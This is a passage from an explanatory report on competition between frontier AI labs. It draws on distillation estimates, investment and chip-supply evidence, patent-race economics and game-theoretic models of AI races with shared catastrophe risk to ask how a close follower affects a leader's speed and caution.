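Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably helps followers most. Epoch roughly estimates that it lets a lab reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and the Chinese lab MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller distilled models do worse. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model nearly as large scored 72.6%, and one about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 28.9%.

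Epoch doubts that all this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a lab that learned a rival's recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would advance in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. Most of a lab's computing power goes to experiments, and copying has not let smaller labs skip them.

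If one lab gives up a position several months behind the leader, another can therefore easily take it using public hints and a rival's outputs, so the leader gains little time. Staying only one month behind takes computing power on the leader's own scale. Few companies have that much, so the lead could lengthen if one of them dropped out.

Other labs can also copy a follower. Anthropic, which once waited for others to go first, accuses Chinese labs of distilling Claude. DeepSeek built some of its smaller R1 models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods. A lab too far behind to narrow the leader's margin can still speed up the labs around it, especially if it publishes its weights.

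### Whether a new lab divides the money or adds to it

A follower also needs money, people and chips, which it may take from the leader or bring in from outside.

Some defenders of the Claude 3 release in 2024 expected a follower to divide investment among the labs. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in an enormous market, and investors would back it with X billion dollars. Once several labs have comparable models, investors can't tell which will win, so they spread their money, and OpenAI and Anthropic get perhaps X/3 each. The total can shrink because price competition lowers expected profits. A related argument concerns Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, which made many of the advances behind modern computing. If monopoly profits paid for that work, competition might have slowed it.

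On this view, a follower could narrow the leader's margin while also slowing progress at the frontier. People worried mainly about the pace of AI progress should welcome that, but it might not reassure those worried mainly that the leader will rush.

Critics reply that X is not fixed, because a new lab finds backers who would never have invested in the first one, hires people from outside the field and orders chips that nobody else would have ordered. It may even help the leader raise more money, since a company can point to a rival when it asks for a larger budget.

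The dispute is about *d*, the amount the leader loses for each dollar the follower gets. If *d* is 1, all the follower's money comes from the leader and total investment doesn't change. If *d* is 0.25, a follower that gets $20 billion takes $5 billion from the leader and adds $15 billion to the total. In the defenders' example with X at 30, OpenAI gets $10 billion instead of $30 billion and Anthropic gets $10 billion, so *d* is 2. The critics think *d* is close to zero, or negative if the leader raises more because of the follower.

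There is some evidence that rival labs divide investment between them. In August 2026, 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, described OpenAI investors who were hedging by also investing in Anthropic. Others worried that OpenAI was burning cash too fast for its growth. OpenAI's sales staff were offering volume discounts to win business customers, and its managers were considering price cuts that might reduce profit margins just before a stock-market listing. This is the kind of price competition between peers that the defenders had predicted.

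But the sums going to each lab kept growing. By late November, according to Parekh, both companies were worth well over a trillion dollars, and Anthropic had committed to buy $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI $750 billion. These sums are hard to reconcile with a *d* of 2, but they don't rule out a *d* of 0.5, since nobody can observe what OpenAI would have raised alone.

Part of Anthropic's money came from a market that OpenAI had underrated. OpenAI's managers had bet on ChatGPT subscriptions, but Claude Code showed that selling tools to programmers and their employers was a bigger opportunity. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue in a little over a year after Claude Code's general release. OpenAI had not yet found those customers, though it might have later, so Anthropic probably brought forward a good deal of spending on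 AI as well as diverting some.

Technology shares fell sharply in January 2025 when DeepSeek's R1, a cheap follower, appeared. The division argument predicts this reaction, because a cheap rival threatens everyone's profits. The fall did not last, and Cloutier and colleagues note that investment in AI infrastructure recovered quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That growth matches Epoch's earlier projection, so it shows no extra jump that could be attributed to a particular follower.

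Meta, which is trying to rejoin the leading group, is the clearest case of added money. According to 卜's July 2026 article *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*, the company planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year. It was adding seven gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and planned to double that to 14 in 2027. Meta can pay for much of this from its advertising business, and it would hardly have given the money to OpenAI if it had stayed out. But some of the spending presumably serves its existing products, so $145 billion overstates what its pursuit of the frontier adds.

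A new follower takes some of its staff from rivals and moves others into frontier work for the first time. Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and used the deal to hire leading researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Those researchers were already working at the frontier, so the hiring moved talent between labs and may have slowed the ones that lost them. The supply of top researchers grows slowly, so a follower takes most of those it needs from its rivals. Meta also reassigned 3,000 of its own engineers to build practice environments for training models. Few of them would otherwise have been doing frontier work, so most of that labour was new.

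So *d* is probably well below 1 for a follower with its own income, but it could be much higher, at least for a while, for a start-up that depends on the same few investors as the leader.

### If the supply of chips is fixed

AI labs turn money into progress mostly by buying chips, and extra money does little if factories can't make more of them. Suppose factories can supply 100 units of AI chips this year. Lab A would get 50, and everyone else, from banks to small software firms, would get the other 50. Then Lab C buys 20. If those 20 would have gone to A, A gets only 30, runs fewer experiments and moves more slowly. If they would have gone to the other buyers, A loses nothing, and the amount of computing at frontier labs rises from 50 to 70 with no increase in the total supply of chips.

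A fixed supply therefore prevents total computing from growing, but frontier computing can still grow. If A has signed for years of capacity in advance, it keeps its share, and a newcomer has to outbid smaller customers instead. Without such contracts, A would get fewer chips for the same money because prices would be higher.

Chip supply looks tight in the short run. *The Epoch Brief* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A lab that joined the front group this quarter would mostly be bidding for chips that somebody else wanted. Over several years, suppliers can build more factories, and large orders give them a reason to. Meta planned to start mass production of its own chip, Iris, in September. It designed the chip with Broadcom and signed multi-year supply agreements with Samsung, SanDisk and Sumitomo Electric. But TSMC, the Taiwanese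 company that makes most of the world's other advanced AI chips, also makes Iris, so a new design adds little capacity until TSMC expands.

So one more follower might slow the leader a little this year and add to the whole field's computing power by 2029. Formal models of AI races often assume either a fixed or a growing pool of resources, and their results depend on which one they assume.

Small followers have little effect on the competition for chips, and they can't slow the leader by taking its supply. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If both had closed, they would have freed capacity equal to less than a tenth of Anthropic's, and every other buyer would have competed for it.

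### Which followers matter most

An additional follower matters a lot if it has computing power on the leader's scale and no other lab is as close. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both fit that description. If either had stayed well back, the other's lead would have been its distance to the third lab. On Raschka's index, that is at most about three months, the gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and less if Google or Meta is closer. Three months is a large change for a leader that otherwise has almost no lead. The change might be twice as large on hacking skills.

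If Meta returned to the front group two months behind two labs that are level, the lead would not change. Its money and chip orders would speed up the field, to the extent that they would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. An open-weight lab with a small budget, three to eight months behind, neither changes the lead nor adds much money or chip demand. It influences the race through what others can learn from its weights and through customers who use it to bargain for lower prices.

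These effects depend on what the leading labs do. While Anthropic and OpenAI are level and both advancing, a third lab two months behind them doesn't affect how long either can pause. If the two agreed to slow down together, the third lab's two-month gap would limit how long they could pause, and a fourth lab one month behind would halve that limit.

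## What the economics of patent races says about leaders and close rivals

Around 1980, economists began to model firms that race to invent the same thing. In the simplest version, two firms spend money on research, the one that finishes first gets a patent worth a large sum, and the other gets nothing. In most early models, past research did not bring a firm closer to the invention, so neither firm could be ahead. Models from 1983 onwards let one firm build a lead, so economists could work out how much a leader spends on research as its rival gets closer.

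### When a small lead makes the rival give up

A tiny lead is sometimes enough to end a patent race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. The patent would pay for one firm's research but not for both. The firms work at the same speed, but one started slightly earlier.

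If both carry on, the early starter always has more experience. It is therefore the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival, and from then on it will never quit. The late starter would still lose money by continuing, so it would have to quit. Because it can foresee this, it quits at once, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. Economists call this *pre-emption*. With its rival gone, the leader does as much research as it would have done alone.

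This result depends on the late starter having no way to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues showed two ways it could *leapfrog* the leader. The research might have two stages, so that a follower who is lucky in the first becomes the favourite. Or each firm might learn of the other's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can speed up and catch the leader before the leader reacts. In both cases firms that are nearly level can compete hard, while a firm far enough behind drops out. Even a follower with a fair chance of winning won't stay in the race unless it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

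AI labs probably meet both conditions. They keep finished models private for months, and a new method can put a trailing lab ahead. In the patent-race model, when rivals learn of each other's progress sooner, followers keep racing only at smaller gaps. This supports the idea that a follower could calm the leader by showing how far behind it is.

### What one more step is worth

A numerical example illustrates the version with a delay. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and Lab A has three steps of research left. In each period, a lab can take one step at a cost of 5, take two steps at a cost of 12, or do nothing. Each lab learns what its rival did only when the period ends. If both labs finish in the same period, the one that has done more research wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

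Without a rival, Lab A would take three slow steps, spend 15 and make 85 from the prize of 100. If Lab B is level with A, either lab would lose by going slowly, because the other would go fast and win. Both therefore go fast for two periods, spend 24 each and tie, so each expects to make 50 − 24 = 26.

The table shows how much A's expected profit would rise if A got one extra step for free, depending on where B is.

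| B's position | A's expected profit | With one extra step | Gain | A's pace before the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with A | 26 | 88 | 62 | Fast |
| One step behind | 82.7 | 90 | 7.3 | Fast about two times in three |
| Two steps behind | 85 | 90 | 5 | Slow |

When B is level with A, the extra step is worth 62 to A because it practically decides the race. A then has two steps left and can finish in one fast period, before B can. When B is two steps behind, B has already given up, so the extra step only saves A the 5 it would have spent on that step.

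In the case in between, B gives up about 96% of the time when it is one step behind, but A still usually goes fast, because B would try to catch up if A were sure to go slowly. A leader may therefore hurry because of a follower that rarely challenges it.

When B catches up with A, the invention arrives in the second period instead of the third, and total spending rises from 15 to 48. If B gets closer but stays at least two steps behind, A doesn't change its pace. So the effect of a narrowing gap depends on how long a step is. In the model, a step is the progress a lab makes at its normal speed before its rival finds out. Given how long OpenAI kept GPT-4 private, a step in AI could plausibly be several months long. The leading labs would then be less than one step apart, and the model predicts that labs that close go fast most of the time.

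### How effort changes as the gap closes

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players competing for a single prize, without luck or delays. In the model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and any effect the rival has on the winner is limited to the first stage. The player closer to the finish doesn't always win, because a firm further back can be stronger if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. A follower that closed the gap would usually change nothing unless it became the stronger player, in which case the former leader would give up.

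In models where research progress depends partly on luck, a close rival does intensify the race. *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis by Vickers (1985), includes a model that resembles a tug-of-war. A firm's effort raises its chance of completing the next stage of research, and the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. The two firms try hard when they are close. Once one has a lead, both cut their effort sharply but don't stop, and the leader will very probably win. Harris and Vickers (1987) developed the idea in *Racing with Uncertainty* and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap shrinks.

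*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) has the model closest to the case of a fast follower. Each firm has to complete two equally hard stages and can see whether its rival has finished the first. A firm can spend more to raise its monthly chance of success, though each further increase costs more. When only one firm has finished the first stage, the leader works harder than the follower. If the follower then finishes it too, both firms increase their effort.

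This happens because the next success matters most when the firms are level. Success then turns an even contest into a win, whereas a leader that succeeds collects a prize it was already likely to win, and a follower that succeeds only draws level. Each firm also responds to the other's extra effort with more of its own. If the cost of research rises with the square of effort, and discounting and fixed costs are negligible, the leader's effort in the model is 57% of what it becomes once the follower catches up, and the follower's starts at 38% of that same amount.

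In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the firm that pulled ahead usually worked harder than it had at the start, because it was closer to the prize, and it would work harder still if the follower caught up. The follower usually worked less after falling behind, and it was likely to quit if fixed costs were high or the prize was small.

Laboratory experiments give this part of the theory mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment named after the Harris and Vickers paper whose model it tests, found that tied players invested more as they neared the end, but that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. A newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), found that the average player tried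 hardest when tied. The claim that rivals compete hardest when level therefore looks better supported than the claim that a clear lead makes the other side give up.

### The firm with less to lose

A leader that already sells a successful product has a reason to innovate less than a challenger. Suppose Lab A earns 10 a month from its current model, and a better model would earn 12. Success adds only 2 a month for A, because the new model replaces the old one, but adds 12 for a challenger that sells nothing. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, an idea from Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum included it in a model of a patent race where the date of discovery is uncertain, and concluded that the challenger may invest more than the incumbent.

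Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite result a year earlier. In their model, firms bid for the patent, and if the incumbent does not get it, the challenger does. Suppose the incumbent earns 12 a month if it wins, but the two labs share the market and earn 4 each if the challenger wins. Winning is then worth 12 − 4 = 8 to the incumbent but only 4 to the challenger, so the incumbent outbids it. Gilbert and Newbery attributed the disagreement to the order in which firms move in each model, not to uncertainty. Vickers concluded that no assumption about the order was entirely satisfactory if firms choose their research spending only once.

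The two results apply to different gaps between a leader and its follower. If the nearest rival is far behind, A will keep earning 10 whether or not it improves its model, so it gains only 2 by hurrying. If a rival is about to release the better model, A will lose the 10 anyway, and will earn 12 if it releases that model first or 4 if the rival does. A follower that gets close therefore removes much of the leader's reason to wait.

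The replacement effect does appear in real industries. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021), a review of this research, describes a study of hard-disk makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms innovated less than new entrants, despite having lower costs, because they did not want to take sales from their own older drives.

### Innovating to escape a close competitor

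Patent-race models usually end when one firm wins. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) instead models firms that keep competing. Each industry has two firms, and each successful research project lowers a firm's costs by one step. A firm that falls behind must catch up with the leader, through its own research or by copying, before it can pull ahead.

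In this model, a firm's incentive to do research depends on how much its profit would rise if it innovated. Two level firms with similar products undercut each other and earn little, while a firm one step ahead can earn a lot. When a follower draws level, the leader's current profit falls, so the leader has more to gain from moving ahead again. Aghion and colleagues found that firms typically do the most research when they are level. Research by either firm can also advance the frontier when they are level, whereas only the leader's research can when one is ahead.

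A leader can have this motive without fearing that the follower will pass it. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year when it is ahead and $4 billion once a rival has matched it. Moving ahead again is worth $6 billion a year, even if the rival has made a binding promise never to lead. A policy of only matching rivals' releases therefore does not remove this incentive.

Competition can also discourage a firm that is behind. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, used a simpler model in which the leader is never more than one step ahead. They treated competition as stronger when tied firms collude less to keep prices high. Stronger competition makes tied firms innovate more to escape it, but makes a laggard innovate less because catching up would earn it only a share of a low-profit market.

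Together, the two effects produce an *inverted U*, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so they stay that way most of the time, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon takes the lead and the discouraged laggard is slow to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time with one firm ahead, and more competition reduces innovation.

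The rise and fall in innovation as competition increases can be small. If the leader's profit is half of what customers spend and laggards can copy at a modest rate (0.2 in the model's units), going from full collusion between level firms to none raises their research effort by about 53% and cuts the laggard's by about 31%, but total innovation varies by only about 4% over the whole range.

The inverted U relates innovation to how hard firms compete for customers, which is separate from how far apart their technology is. A price war between two level labs moves them along the curve. When a follower catches up, the two firms go from unequal to level, and in this model the former leader starts innovating again. Competition can also discourage labs further back. If Anthropic and OpenAI competed away most of their profits, a third lab would have less to gain from catching up with them.

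### How well the inverted U has held up

The original evidence covers 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. In the 2005 paper, Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins. Patenting rose as margins fell to about 5% of sales, then declined as margins fell further.

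Innovation can change profit margins, so the study also used events that altered competition for other reasons, such as privatisations, the European single market and the rulings of Britain's competition authority. The relationship between competition and patenting was still hump-shaped. With research spending in place of patents, the curve had a similar shape but was not statistically significant, on a much smaller sample. Industries whose firms had similar productivity innovated more at every level of competition, and this finding bears more directly on close followers than the hump does.

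Later studies disagree. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, studies in Switzerland, the Netherlands, France and South Africa found support for the inverted U. An American study found that innovation fell as competition increased, and a Spanish one found that it rose. Another paper argued that the 2005 result came from a badly specified model. Using the same kind of data, it found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before 1982, when the United States set up a specialised appeals court for patents, and none afterwards.

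Competition from Chinese imports seems to have raised patenting in Europe and lowered it in the United States. Griffith and Van Reenen suggest that European markets were less competitive to begin with and so were still on the rising side of the curve. That may be right, but a curve that rises and then falls can fit almost any result if researchers decide where each industry sits on it after seeing the result. Griffith, one of the economists who proposed the inverted U, and Van Reenen conclude in their review that it "has held up reasonably well" and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative.

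Studies of single industries address the effect of an additional follower more directly. One study of computer processors estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more if its smaller rival AMD had not existed, though customers would have paid higher prices. Processors last for years, so Intel had to keep improving them to persuade its existing customers to buy again. A study of hard disks from 1996 to 2016 found that innovation rose when the industry went from one firm to two and from two to three, but that the effect of further firms was unclear. If AI resembles hard disks, a second or third lab near the frontier speeds up progress more reliably than a fifth.

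### Where AI labs differ from firms in a patent race

Pre-emption depends on the loser getting nothing. An AI lab in second place still has customers and can still raise money, as Anthropic did while it trailed OpenAI. Followers have little reason to quit, so a leader can't count on a small lead to make them quit. The leader also loses less by being overtaken than in the worked example. If first place were worth 100 and second place 60, the labs would be racing only for the difference of 40.

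The single-prize models would fit AI labs better if one lab's lead compounded, as Anthropic expects the American lead to do. They would also fit better if a lab's managers only believed its lead would compound, since a lab that expects a small lead to become permanent will compete for it as if second place were worthless.

AI labs also differ from firms in a patent race because they quickly copy much of what a rival releases, whereas a patent stops the loser from using the invention. This makes the model of step-by-step innovation by Aghion and colleagues a better guide than the patent races. In that model, a little copying usually speeds up growth because it keeps bringing firms level, but very easy copying slows growth because a firm loses its lead before it recovers what it spent on research. Investment in AI is still growing quickly, so the labs are probably not near the point where copying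 makes research pointless. A lab that follows at low cost is therefore more likely to speed up the leader than to discourage it.

None of these models includes accident costs or safety work. Firms choose only how fast to go, and the worst result of going too fast is that two firms waste money on the same research. A leader that slows down after a rival drops out does so only to save money. The models therefore support the critics of fast-following only on the claim that a close rival makes capabilities advance faster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how far competing firms would push a dangerous technology by replacing the single prize with continuing profits and adding a risk of disaster that grows as the frontier advances.

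## Models of AI races in which every lab shares the risk of catastrophe

Unlike patent-race models, models of AI races include the possibility that a disaster at one lab ruins the others too. Economists can therefore use them to study whether a close follower makes the leader less careful as well as faster, and to separate the effect of a smaller gap between labs from the effect of having more labs.

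### The lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

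A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The best team then always wins, with a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It accepts defeat as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can take precautions up to that level. If the leader took more, the second team would cut its own safety to win.

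With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the second team halves that lead, the chance rises to 80%. With *e* = 0.5, the same change raises it from 20% to 60%. So the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, as critics of fast-following claim, but only until the leader is completely safe. With *e* = 0.5, a follower that cuts the lead from 1.2 to 0.8 does not change the risk, because the leader is completely safe at either lead.

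The second team's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, because the second team decides whether to gamble. If a follower truly didn't mind coming second, its *e* would be 0, and the leader could be completely safe with any lead, however small, as long as it knew this about the follower.

In this version, adding teams changes the risk only by changing the capability gap between the best two. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so with *e* = 1 the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

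### What rivals know about the gap

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can even reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. Consider a case where capabilities range from 0 to 6, so that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and enmity between teams (*e*) is 0.5. By their formulas, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5% when capabilities are private, but raises it from 8% to 19% when they are public.

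The leader always wins in that model, which is unrealistic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so a lead only improves the odds of winning. When two states learn about each other's progress, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. On balance, the race was safer when this information was public than when it was private, unless a small lead was nearly decisive.

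Their historical example is the atomic bomb. American officials did not know how far Germany's bomb program had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

A follower that is a year behind could calm the leader by showing how far behind it is, but one that is two months behind would confirm the leader's fears by doing so.

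### More labs sharing a fixed pool of resources

More labs can also make each lab less careful when there is no gap between them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level, which falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. With *e* = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, that level is 0.5 with two teams and 0.25 with four. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the cut makes catastrophe more likely only if that team wins, which happens in one of *n* races on average, so each team has less reason to be careful as *n* grows.

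Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. The firms have a limited pool of resources to split between speed and safety. When more firms divide the same pool, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

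They also found that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026), a university account of the research, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result for two players, in which the shared risk cancels out of each player's decision and both deploy too early.

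A fixed pool of money fits start-ups that share the same investors better than it fits Meta. Extra money always speeds up development, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of it on safety.

In the same model, if one lab can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its competitors slow down too.

### More labs with computing power of their own

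*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each new lab brings its own chips, so its arrival doesn't reduce the other labs' computing power. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

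A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

Gan worked out how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab accepts it. This hurdle is

N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of labs.
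- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the same money a month later. Gan set it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, or how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a year's by 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). Gan assumed that Π = 3B, so π is one half with three labs.

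With three labs, each racing lab would accept a month of delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Racing labs require a much larger reduction because delay lowers a lab's chance at the prize, and because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

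| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are scenarios, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. The row for three labs is therefore an input. The model produces the differences between the rows, which depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. With a catastrophe probability of 25% instead of 75%, the three labs' hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month.

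The steep rise from two labs to four also depends on how Gan counted the danger. At any given research share, the total danger stays the same however many labs there are, so each of four labs is half as dangerous as each of two. This isolates the effect of competition, but in reality a fourth lab is another source of danger. In a second version, each lab's danger stays the same as labs are added. Gan's formula for that version gives a hurdle of 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four. The fourth lab makes the others very slightly more willing to wait, because the expected prize is smaller compared with the business each lab already has. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, since there is another dangerous lab.

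Gan also asked what happens if one of the three labs nearly stops, which is close to asking what an additional follower changes. The other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, their takeoff lasts about 20 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan's figures imply that the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two hadn't reacted. So about 14 of the 18 points come from having one fewer dangerous lab, and only about 4 from the rivals' slower pace.

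In this scenario, most of the harm from a third lab comes from the risk that it causes a catastrophe itself, and a small part comes from hurrying the others. If the third lab used much safer methods than its rivals, most of that risk would disappear, but it might hurry them just as much.

Labs might also copy a careful follower's safety practices. Gan modeled this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The labs used some of the added safety to go faster, raising research from 50% to 75% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe fell to 54%, a large improvement, but it fell to 4% when the same safety share was combined with a common rule on speed.

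### What closing the gap changes in the same model

All of Gan's labs start from the same position, but the payoff formula also covers labs that expect to arrive at different times. The figures in this part are calculated from that formula, and Gan did not publish them.

If *p* is a lab's chance of winning the prize, arriving a month sooner raises the lab's expected value by a fraction κΠ*p*(1 − *p*)/(Π*p* + B). For two level labs, with Π still equal to 3B, *p* is one half and each month a lab saves raises its expected value by a fraction 0.30κ.

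| Follower's distance behind | Leader's chance of the prize | Leader's gain per month saved | Follower's gain per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 0.30κ | 0.30κ |
| 3 months | 56% | 0.28κ | 0.32κ |
| 6 months | 61% | 0.25κ | 0.33κ |
| 12 months | 71% | 0.20κ | 0.33κ |
| 24 months | 86% | 0.10κ | 0.26κ |

When the gap is one year, the leader gains 0.20κ for each month it saves and the follower gains 0.33κ. The leader gains less because it is already likely to win and has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the follower catches up, the leader's gain rises by about half, while the follower's falls slightly, to 0.30κ. The follower gains most from speed when it is about nine months behind. Further back, its incentive to speed up weakens, as it does for laggards in many patent races.

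If each lab still counts half of the danger it creates, a leader that is a year ahead would accept a month of delay for a cut in hazard of at least 3.5%. If the labs were level, it would require at least 5.0%. Critics of fast-following expect an effect in this direction, but its size depends on the starting gap. Closing a lead of three months, roughly the distance between the top two labs and the best open-weight model in late 2026, raises the leader's gain from speed by only 8%.

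The calculation uses Gan's low κ, under which a year's head start gives a lab only 2.5 to 1 odds of winning. If a small lead decided the contest, a few months would matter far more. The calculation covers only the reward for speed. The leader's actual pace also depends on how much danger a month of delay removes, and that amount changes as labs speed up or slow down.

### A leader that waits for its follower

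In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily, at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a risk that stays the same or grows as it moves further past the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

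Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can race, developing at top speed, or pace, keeping to the speed at which safety advances. They looked for equilibria, plans that neither firm would want to abandon alone. The equilibria depend on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise in one number, the effective hazard.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race, and permanent pacing can't be sustained because each firm would rather race whatever the other does. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

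Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. By their formulas, two evenly matched firms that pace forever each get 0.40 per unit of their initial profit, and two that race each get 0.345. Both would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both race.

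In the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at top speed until it catches up with the leader. The leader may slow down or pause at once, or race a little further first, but it eventually lets the follower catch up. Both then keep to the safety threshold. If safety is too far behind when the game begins, the leader never waits for the follower.

Whether the leader should wait depends on what the follower does after catching up. In the paper's example, the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the safe speed, lets the follower catch up, and both then stay at that speed, its payoff is 0.370 by the paper's formulas. If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, which is less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start. The leader therefore does better to wait only if the follower will stop racing, and, as with Lab A and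 Lab B, it has to judge that beforehand.

A close follower can make the leader more willing to slow down, provided that the follower stops when it catches up. This is the opposite of the effect that critics of fast-following describe. If the lead is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the follower takes four times as long to catch up, so the gains from pacing together come later. Waiting then brings the leader 0.339, even if the follower will stop, while racing still brings 0.345, so the leader races.

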